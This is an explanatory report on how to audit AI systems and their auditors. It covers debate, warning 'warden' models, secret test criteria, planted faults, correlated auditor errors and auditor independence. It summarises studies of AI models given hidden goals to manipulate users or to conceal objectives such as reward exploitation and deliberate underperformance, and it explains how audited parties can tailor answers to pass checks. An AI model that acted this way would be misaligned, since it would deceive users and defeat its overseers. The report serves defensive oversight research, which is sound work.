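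In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a partial solution. One system breaks its claim into smaller ones, and a second system estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second doesn't have to find the exact flaw. They prove that an honest debater can then win without doing vastly more work than a dishonest one. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. A real safety argument may not be stable. An auditor can take a simpler precaution and refuse to count an argument in the system's favour if neither she nor the opponent can check it in the time available.

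### A second model that warns the auditor

An auditor can talk to one AI system while a second watches and alerts the auditor only when it detects manipulation. This is less involved than a debate, in which two systems argue throughout. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 120 people recruited online. Each made four decisions while chatting with an AI: which of two candidates to hire, which files a coding agent could open, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. The AI had a hidden goal in two of the four decisions, chosen at random, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate, and gave honest help in the other two.

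In half of the experiment, a second, weaker model called a "warden" read the conversation after each of the AI's messages. It could send the user a note of two or three sentences, which the first AI never saw, but it couldn't block anything. Users made the choice the adversarial AI wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. For hiring it was only 19 points, which was not statistically significant.

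When the AI was honest, however, users with a warden made the right choice less often, by 8.6 points on average. The researchers also ran conversations about 14 kinds of decision, with AI models in place of the users.

| Who made the decision | Adversary succeeded, no warden | Adversary succeeded, with warden | Loss of right choices when the AI was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.4% | 30.4% | 8.6 points |
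| AI models | 34.7% | 12.3% | 14.8 points |

Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. Going by the figures for people, a warden prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a manipulative AI and causes about 9 in every 100 with an honest one. If all bad decisions are equally bad, a warden does more good than harm once about one conversation in five is manipulative. If missing a manipulation is ten times as bad as wrongly distrusting honest help, one in 42 is enough. The second weighting may well be right for an auditor of a system that could do serious damage.

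The warden's mistakes could be worse in an audit than these averages suggest. In the hiring task, it sometimes treated an ordinary discussion of a candidate's weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In one case, it accused an honest AI of raising doubts in order to change the user's choice, but an auditor needs someone to raise doubts about a verdict. In the investment task, it reinforced some users' fear of losses by presenting honest advice about average returns as suspicious. A warden that shares the auditor's prior belief could similarly protect that belief from good arguments.

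Users had little way to tell wrong warnings from right ones. They rated their trust in the warden 3.9 out of 5 before anyone had explained the study to them. The experiment did not test a warden that deliberately misled people, but such a warden would have a strong advantage, because the system it accused would never see the accusation and so couldn't answer it. The warden's silence could also mislead an auditor who came to treat it as a sign that nothing was wrong.

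The content of the warnings offers some protection. When AI models made the decisions, full warnings lowered the adversary's success rate by 23 points more than a bare notice of risk. One correct warning in the human study was that a website project didn't need access to the user's whole home directory. An auditor can check that herself, unlike a claim about what the other system intends. She should log each warning as she would any other argument, and treat it as a reason to look at something specific.

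A warden doesn't need to be as capable as the system it watches. In the simulations, the weakest wardens cut the adversary's success rate to 13.5% and the strongest to 10.8%. Telling the AI decision-makers to be sceptical also worked fairly well, though not as well as the better wardens. Preparation may help people too. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people either watched a video on the history of AI or did an exercise in which they played a language model in training. The exercise lowered the odds that an AI would persuade them by 42%, though the uncertainty range is about 4% to 65%. It also appeared to make people less willing to give to a real charity, so some of the effect may have been general wariness.

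### Keeping the auditor's knowledge private

The auditor has to control what information reaches the party she is auditing as well as what reaches her, because a developer who knows what she will check can prepare answers that satisfy her.

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove this for fairness audits. A platform uses a model, h, to make yes-or-no decisions, for example about loans. An auditor sends it a set of cases and measures the gap between the approval rates of two groups, which researchers call demographic parity:

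μ(h) = P(approved | group 1) − P(approved | group 0)

The platform passes if the gap is close to zero. But the auditor sees only the answers the platform sends her, so the platform can change some of them and keep using an unfair model for its customers. The risk is realistic because regulators often have to announce an audit in advance.

To detect this, she needs some idea of what honest answers would look like. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this her prior, and define it as the set of models she could reasonably expect to see. She accepts answers only if they are both fair and within this set. They first show that this check is useless if the platform knows the set. If the set contains at least one fair model, the platform can send her that model's answers and appear both fair and honest, however it treats its customers.

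The auditor can instead keep her prior private. She collects cases for which she knows the correct decision and doesn't show anyone her answers. A platform that changes its honest answers to close the gap will usually introduce mistakes, so she suspects manipulation if it makes more mistakes than a good model should.

An invented example shows why secrecy matters. Suppose the auditor sends the platform 100 cases from each group and will accept an error rate of up to 12%. The platform's real model approves 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 0. It makes 20 mistakes in all (10%), 10 of which are wrongful refusals in group 0. To close the approval gap, the platform changes 20 of its 60 refusals in group 0 to approvals.

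- If it doesn't know her answers and chooses at random, about 3 of the changes will correct a wrongful refusal and 17 will create a new mistake. It then has 34 mistakes, or 17%, and she catches it.
- If it knows her answers, it can correct all 10 wrongful refusals and create only 10 new mistakes. It still has 20 mistakes, or 10%, and it passes with a gap of zero.

A real platform would do better than chance even without the auditor's answers, because it could change the decisions where its model's confidence was lowest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested several such strategies on US census data about employment and on photographs of celebrities. The platform could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. They then varied the number of cases the auditor received from 100 to 5,000. For one easy task, judging whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the unfairness the platform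 could hide fell to almost nothing as the number of cases grew. In the other three setups, the platform could always hide some. When even good models make many mistakes, the auditor has to tolerate mistakes, and the platform can hide its changes among them.

The method also depends on the auditor's private data. If the correct answers in her dataset already give both groups the same approval rate, a platform that adjusts its answers to make the rates more equal also brings those answers closer to hers. Under the paper's assumptions, she then has zero chance of detecting the manipulation.

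The analysis is a worst case in one respect, because it assumes that the platform can recognise every audit question and sees them all before answering any. An auditor who poses as ordinary customers and sends questions one at a time is harder to fool. In *Antagonistic audits of AIs*, Le Merrer also suggests comparing what a platform tells the auditor with information from another source. He warns against relying on the platform's explanations. Like a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away for their race and blames their shoes, a platform can invent an innocent rule that gives the same decision and present it as the reason.

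The proof is about fairness, but the same reasoning applies to any audit where the audited party can tailor its answers. If a developer knows which 200 questions an auditor will use to test a chatbot for dangerous advice, it can train the chatbot to refuse those 200. Models can also learn public test questions without anyone intending it, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified.

If an auditor keeps her criteria secret, outsiders can't see whether she changed them halfway through the audit. She can let them check by putting her questions, answers and limits in a file before the audit and publishing the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file but that doesn't reveal its contents. After the audit, she shows the file to a regulator or the public, who can recalculate the code and confirm that she changed nothing. If the platform sees the file too, she will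 need new questions for the next audit.

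## Testing the auditor with known faults

Blinding, a fixed order of work and secret questions should make an auditor's verdicts more reliable, but they don't show how reliable the verdicts are. A client can measure that by mixing items with known answers into the auditor's ordinary work and counting how many the auditor gets right.

### Planting and scoring

Suppose a company wants to test a reviewer of AI-written code. Over several months, a colleague secretly adds 120 changes to her queue. He has planted a fault in 20 of them and believes the other 100 are sound. He keeps a private list of the 120 changes and makes sure none can reach the product, even if she approves them. She flags 14 of the 20 faulty changes and 10 of the 100 sound ones, so he estimates her detection rate at 70% and her false alarm rate at 10%.

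He should report the two rates together, since she could have found every planted fault by flagging all 120 changes.

Confirming that an item is sound is harder than confirming that it is faulty. If she flags one of the 100 supposedly sound changes, her colleague should look for a real fault before he counts a false alarm. Medical researchers can wait to see whether disease appears. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists with 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) from patients with cancer and 50 from patients who showed no sign of it for at least two more years. A company could similarly use code that has run for years without trouble, although that code could still contain a fault that rarely causes a failure.

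### How many faults to plant

Twenty faults give only a rough estimate, because the reviewer may have been lucky or unlucky with those particular ones. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. If she finds a share p of n planted faults, one standard version, the Wilson interval, has these two ends:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

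| Planted faults found | Estimated detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 56 of 80 | 70% | 59% to 79% |
| 224 of 320 | 70% | 65% to 75% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted faults. The width matters to anyone who relies on her verdicts. If one item in ten is faulty and she wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, 6.0% of the items she passes would be faulty at the low end of the first interval and 1.8% at the high end.

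Showing that a reviewer has a very high detection rate takes a long test. To show with 95% confidence that she finds at least 90% of faults, she would have to find every fault in a test of 29, because a reviewer who finds just under 90% would do that less than 5% of the time. To show that she finds at least 99%, she would have to find every fault in a test of 299.

An overall detection rate can also hide a weakness. Her 14 detections might include all ten missing security checks but only four of the ten rounding errors. Her colleague should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of fault, although each rate will have a wider interval.

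He can also use the planted faults to estimate how many real ones she missed. If she found 7 real faults in the same months, and she finds real faults as often as planted ones, there were probably about 10 in all. Based on the interval for 14 out of 20, the total could be from about 8 to 15, and allowing for luck in how many real faults she found would widen that range.

### A test for deference

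A reviewer who finds 70% of faults on her own might find far fewer when the system explains its work. To measure this, her colleague can prepare three versions of each item with the same code: one with no explanation, one with a correct explanation and one with a wrong explanation. For the bill-splitting code, a correct explanation would be that three payments of £3.33 leave a penny unpaid, and a wrong one would be that the shares always cover the bill. For sound code, a wrong explanation would be that it contains a fault.

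No reviewer should see two versions of the same item, because she might remember it. Her colleague can give different versions to different reviewers, or test one reviewer on sets of closely matched items. He could have the system itself argue for each verdict, so that the wrong explanations are as fluent as the correct ones. Here are some invented results for one reviewer:

| Explanation shown with the code | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
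|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 10% |
| Correct | 90% | 5% |
| Wrong | 35% | 25% |

Her verdicts followed the explanation in both directions, which is a sign of deference and not just of leniency.

Correct explanations raised her detection rate by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 35. So explanations would help her find more faults only if the system pointed out the fault in more than 64% of faulty items (35 ÷ 55). An agent that submits code as finished will seldom point out a fault, because it would probably have fixed any fault it noticed. On real faults, her detection rate is likely to be closer to 35% than to 90%.

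This test also needs many items, because with only 20 faulty items in each version, the true drop caused by wrong explanations could be anywhere from about 5 to 60 points.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener finds it and gives her feedback. Many countries require airports to use it. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of the fake threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

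Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the projected threats. This detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so an airport that judges its screeners by it gives them a reason to flag more bags.

The fake threats can also look unrealistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and estimated that 34% of the fake threats had a visible flaw or an implausible setting. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the images in which the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it had added one to a bag. A screener who spots an impossible image gets credit for finding a weapon, so the 88% figure may overstate how many real weapons screeners would find.

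Outsiders can't easily check how much it overstates this, because performance data from the system are classified (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Projecting threats also makes them less rare, and people are more likely to miss what they seldom see. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The pooled experiments by Caruso and colleagues showed that when targets are rare, people mainly demand more evidence before reporting one.

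Evans and colleagues tested whether this happens to professionals at work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with invented patient names, 50 of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of patients with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers on average.

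Most of the missed cancers could be seen. In the later session, all six radiologists found the same 7 of the 15, and each of the other 8 was found by at least one of them. The false alarm rate was slightly lower in the clinic (20%, against 27%), but the difference could be due to chance.

The clinic and the study session differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed the patients were real, which would have made the difference in results smaller. But the change in threshold may not explain the whole difference. The published rates imply that d′, the measure of ability, was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the study session. The radiologists may therefore have read less thoroughly in the clinic as well as demanding more evidence, though 100 cases are too few to be sure.

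A client who tests an auditor on a batch in which half of the items are faulty will therefore probably overestimate how many faults she finds in ordinary work. He should plant faults sparsely, but this makes the test slow. If he wants 80 planted faults and no more than one in 50 items, she has to review at least 4,000 items. He could spread the test over a team, as Evans and colleagues did with radiologists. But each radiologist saw only about eight test cases, so the results describe the group and not any one person.

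The rarity of each kind of fault also matters. Players of a baggage-search game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An auditor who often sees minor faults may still miss a serious kind that she has never seen.

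Rarity can make people stricter as well as more lenient. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, they began to include milder cases in it. Auditors seldom get feedback, so an auditor might drift in either direction, and her client can't tell which without testing her.

### How planted faults change the search

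Planted faults can improve an auditor's work as well as measure it. Becker and colleagues had students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each response, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays.

The benefit did not extend to other targets. In another experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted letter was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter the researchers planted more often, which may explain the result. If a client plants only missing security checks, his reviewer may learn to look for those, and her score will rise without her getting better at finding other faults.

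These displays were very simple, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. In harder tasks, the benefit may come with more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier tests of seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Planting may also not be the best use of an auditor's time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding planted cases did not make screening more sensitive than having two people check each scan.

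A client who stops planting faults after the test can't assume that the detection rate he measured will last. He would do better to keep planting a few faults of many kinds and to tell the auditor which ones she missed.

### Models with a hidden aim

To test whether auditors can find a hidden aim, someone has to train a model to have one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the aim of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

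This shows that auditors can find such an aim, but not how often they would. Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of 30% to 95% for the success rate, and all four examined the same model. The same people cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. The result may also depend on the kind of aim and on what the auditors can inspect. In another 2025 exercise, access to only the models' inputs and outputs was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

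A group that included Marks then replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this work from one model to 56. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained four versions of a Llama model, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it.

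The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that is now about a year old. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| What the AI auditor could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
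| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of another AI auditor's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many replies that the model had to continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text that the model continued | 58.0% |

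In the last three rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the auditor had to write its own, the same techniques worked no better than chat, partly because the auditor used them badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the auditor never tried it.

Some tools misled the auditor. The adjustment meant to make models honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. The summaries seem to have affected the auditor much as anchoring affects people. When it read them, it asked about a third as many questions of its own, and in half of these audits it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. It became better at noticing models that deferred to users (41 of 64 audits, up from 17) but worse at noticing models that withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from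 60).

A client couldn't rely on even the 58% figure as a detection rate. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the auditor would accuse a sound one. The auditor also had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a client who receives ten accusations still has to work out which one is true. Including some models with no planted behaviour, and asking for a single verdict with a confidence level, would make the exercise closer to a real audit.

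### When a good score is misleading

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas an aim that arises by accident may leave more diffuse traces. Reusing faults that people missed can make a test more realistic. Some of the cancers in the study by Evans and colleagues came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal. Similarly, a software company could undo the fix for an old bug that its reviewers missed. This works less well for AI auditors if the fix is public, because they may have seen it in training.

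People can only plant faults they think of. If the person planting them trained with the auditor, he may leave out the kinds neither would notice, and she will score well despite this blind spot. AI auditors could have the same problem. In the experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, one Claude model wrote the conversations that taught some of the models their hidden behaviour, and another Claude model did the auditing. The client can reduce the risk by having several people with different backgrounds plant faults independently.

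An auditor may also be able to tell which items are planted, and then her score shows little about the rest of her work. Her client can check this by asking her afterwards to pick out the planted items from a mixed list, and discount the score if she does much better than chance. If she only knows that some items are planted, she may take more care with every item, which does no harm while the planting continues.

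An auditor that scores well on today's systems may not do as well on a more capable one. Tools that read or altered models' internal activity raised the AI auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models. On models that had learned to conceal their behaviour more thoroughly, the same tools lowered its success by about 4 percentage points. On the hardest group, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and none improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A client who had tested his auditor only on the easier models would have bought the wrong tools and expected too much of them. He should repeat the test whenever the systems change, and include real faults from the newest system as soon as anyone finds them.

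## Adding auditors and keeping them independent

If planted faults show that an auditor misses 30% of what she should find, her client can hire a second auditor to check the same items. If the second also misses 30%, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9% of the faults (0.3 × 0.3). But two auditors are likely to miss many of the same faults, because some are hard for anyone to see, and because the auditors may have had the same training, used the same tools or read the same misleading explanation.

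### What a second auditor adds

The correlation between two auditors' misses, written ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the auditors always miss the same faults. When each auditor misses a share p of the faults, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%. The result is the same as if the second auditor copied the first one's verdicts on half of the faults and judged the other half independently.

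A second auditor also adds false alarms if the client follows up everything that either auditor flags. The table assumes that 10% of items are faulty, each auditor wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and false alarms overlap as much as misses do.

| Who checks the items | Faults missed | Sound items wrongly flagged | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 30% | 10% | 3.6% |
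| Two auditors, correlation 0 | 9% | 19% | 1.2% |
| Two auditors, correlation 0.5 | 19.5% | 14.5% | 2.5% |
| Two auditors, correlation 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.6% |

The client loses the benefit of a second auditor if he acts only when both auditors flag an item. If their misses are unrelated, the two would together let through 51% of faults, more than either would alone.

Hiring more auditors of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of missing any given fault. For half of the faults, either all the auditors miss the fault or none do, and for the other half, they miss faults independently. Three auditors would together miss about 16% of faults, and a hundred would still miss 15%. The client would do better to add someone who works differently, for example by running the code that the others only read.

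### Estimating what both auditors missed

When two auditors work separately, the client can also use the number of faults they both found to estimate roughly how many remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking some and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one auditor finds 12 real faults in a program and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second auditor found 6 of the first auditor's 12, so she seems to find about half of all faults. Her 10 faults would then be half of a total of 20. In general,

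estimated total = (faults found by A × faults found by B) ÷ faults found by both

Together they found 16 different faults (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain.

Now suppose that both auditors first read the agent's explanation, which directs them both to the same parts of the program. They still find 12 and 10 faults, but 9 are in common. The estimated total falls to about 13, and they have found 13 different faults, so the audit looks complete. If the program has 20 faults, they have missed 7, which is three more than they would have missed without reading the explanation.

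The estimate can also be too high. If one auditor concentrates on security and the other on arithmetic, they may have only 2 faults in common, and the formula would give a total of 60. Chance also matters with numbers this small. With 5 faults in common instead of 6, the estimate would be 24, and with 7 it would be about 17.

A client using this method should keep the auditors apart and hold back the system's explanation until both have submitted their findings. Even then, the client should usually treat the estimate as a minimum, because a fault that is hard for one auditor to find is probably hard for the other.

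### AI systems as extra auditors

An AI system is the obvious choice for a second auditor because it costs little and can read far more than a person. But if a company uses several AI auditors, they may differ less from one another than the company expects.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on standard test questions. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Some of these pairs were closely related, such as two versions of Meta's Llama. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had disclosed a direct relationship between them. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, also found that models' wrong answers were systematically correlated.

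These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used directly in the formula for two auditors. They do suggest that the errors have common causes. If a question had three equally plausible wrong answers, two models that erred independently would choose the same one only a third of the time. Real wrong answers aren't equally plausible, so we should expect some extra agreement even between unrelated models.

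More accurate models also had more similar errors. This could make a second AI auditor less useful as models improve, even while the audit as a whole gets better. Suppose today's models each miss 30% of faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Adding a second model cuts the share of faults missed from 30% to about 15%. If later models each miss 10% with a correlation of 0.6, adding a second cuts the share only from 10% to 6.4%.

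Using the same model to do the work and to audit it is riskier still. Chen and colleagues cite research on "self-preference", in which models rate their own outputs more highly because those outputs are more familiar to them. Models can also judge an action more leniently when it is presented as their own earlier work. A company whose code is written mostly by Claude should therefore have a model from another developer review it, though the two models may still make the same mistakes.

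### How another system's account affects an AI auditor

The restaurant experiment by Chen and colleagues, which covered 4,551 judgements on 19 tasks, found the opposite of what clients often worry about, which is that one AI system will talk another into approving bad work. In the most elaborate account of its work, the AI assistant said it had re-examined the requirement that a faulty recommendation broke.

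The auditors still caught nearly every fault, but they wrongly rejected 39% of sound recommendations when the assistant gave no account and 60% when it gave the most elaborate one. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70% only because they became more suspicious; their ability to tell good recommendations from bad (d′) went from 2.4 to 2.7.

Two Claude models changed little, while three open-weight models from other developers became much more suspicious. Labelling each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described helped all five. Even with labels, the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 65% as the account became more elaborate. That model's confidence scores didn't help identify its mistakes either, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

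Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of all items are faulty, an auditor's extra suspicion is worthwhile only if missing a fault is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If one item in ten were faulty and the auditor's error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be at least about 135 times as harmful. They suggest removing or shortening the account before the auditor sees it, or giving one model the account to verify and another the output to judge.

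In these tasks, the auditors could see all of the evidence against a faulty recommendation, and nobody answered their objections. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an informal test in which an AI system could reply to the auditor. In 150 cases about purchasing, access to systems and the release of models, an AI "actor" defended a decision that the evidence didn't quite support. An AI auditor gave a first verdict, the actor usually responded, and the auditor gave a final verdict.

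In 12% of cases, the auditor objected, received no new evidence, and still declared the decision compliant, sometimes with caveats. Telling the auditor not to accept confidence or polished explanations in place of evidence reduced this to 4%. In 25 cases where the actor couldn't reply, the auditor never wrongly declared a decision compliant. But that is a small sample, and an auditor that fails 12% of the time would have no failures in 25 cases about 4% of the time.

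The test also can't show whether the warning made the auditor more discerning or harsher towards good and bad decisions alike. Every decision in the test lacked sufficient evidence, so an auditor that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

A client can let the audited system reply and still limit its influence on the auditor. The blog's author proposes that once an auditor objects that a requirement lacks support, it may withdraw the objection only if the actor supplies evidence that meets the requirement, or if the auditor drops the requirement and explains why. The author admits this may be too strict, because a new analysis of the same facts can also be a good reason to withdraw an objection.

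Even copies of the same AI auditor can add something if they start afresh and pursue different leads. In an exercise that Anthropic reported in July 2025, an autonomous AI agent found the cause of a model's strange behaviour in 13% of its investigations. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that copies add less if they read one another's notes too early.

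### What people and AI systems each catch

A person and an AI system probably miss different faults more often than two similar models do. An AI auditor could check thousands of split restaurant bills and report each one that doesn't add up. A manager might object that the same person always pays the extra penny, but the AI would have no reason to if it worked only from the written rules.

OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro provides some evidence of such differences. Engineers objected to overly lenient tests more than twice as often as the supervised AI agents did. The engineers may have been wrong in some cases, but a client who relied on the agents would not have heard the objections that only the engineers raised.

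Pairing a human auditor with an AI only helps if the person doesn't simply follow the AI. In the code review experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers working alone found 50% of the planted problems and GPT-4 found 42%. Their combined findings would have covered about 71% if their misses had been unrelated. But developers who started from GPT-4's review did no better than those who worked alone. To get more of the possible gain, a client should have the person and the AI submit their findings separately and then merge the lists.

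A common cause of shared errors among auditors is that the same client chooses and pays them all. Each auditor then has a reason to be lenient, and the client can favour those who are. They may overlook the same awkward facts even if they work separately.

### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on auditors' interests comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, the state's High Court introduced private environmental audits because government inspections did not seem to be working. Factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the regulator.

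The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and get a new certificate every two years. Auditors could audit a factory for at most three years in a row and could lose their certificate for false reports. But the factories chose and paid them. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so auditors were probably making up some of the results.

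Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of doing the work properly.
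- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose results were closest to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Rechecking a fifth of the measurements is a stronger deterrent than it may seem. If an auditor falsifies five measurements and the engineers choose which ones to recheck at random, they have about a 67% chance of rechecking at least one of the five. With ten false measurements, the chance is about 89%.

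To see how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to factories outside the reform. For particulates, a form of air pollution, only 7% of the auditors' readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers'. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to comply but not low enough to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

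The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, about 44% of readings were actually above the limit, and auditors reported about 16% of readings as above it. If they never invented a violation, they were reporting roughly 35% of the real ones. By the same rough calculation, auditors in the reform were reporting about 88%, if their factories were equally dirty at the time of the comparison.

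Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories in the reform than at the others. Better auditors can't explain the change, since these firms already knew how to measure pollution. They reported more under the reform because an accurate report could no longer lose them a client.

The factories responded by cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mainly in water pollution and among the worst polluters, who had the most to fear because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the drop is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few factories with very high readings influenced it. When the researchers cap those readings, the drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

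Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part of the reform contributed, because every factory in it got all of them. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent results if nobody rechecked the work, and an honest auditor could still lose clients without random assignment. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers hadn't assigned it at random.

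### Credit ratings and other paid verdicts

Credit rating agencies show what can happen when clients choose who evaluates them and nobody rechecks the results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid agencies to rate how safe the bundles were. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank that didn't get the top rating could take its business to a more compliant agency. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came years later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival.

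Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies that support this account. One found that a rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than its business team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared how two agencies rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

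*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes similar findings from other kinds of audit. Car owners who can choose an inspector choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Financial auditors who hope to sell a client other services tend to do worse audits, though one study found no such effect on the quality of expert reports on takeovers.

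The evidence is mixed on whether replacing auditors regularly is a good way to keep them from growing too familiar with a client. A new auditor brings a new perspective but has to learn how the client's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this takes a long time, a regulator could assign each auditor for several years. That would probably suit AI companies better than a new auditor every year.

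### Who chooses the auditor of an AI company

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The table compares the Act's rules with the two systems in Gujarat.

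| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reform | Illinois, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer |
| Can pay depend on the verdict? | In practice, yes | No, but accuracy earned a bonus in the second year | No |
| Who rechecks the work | Almost nobody | Independent engineers | The Act requires no recheck |
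| What the regulator receives | The report | The report | A redacted report |

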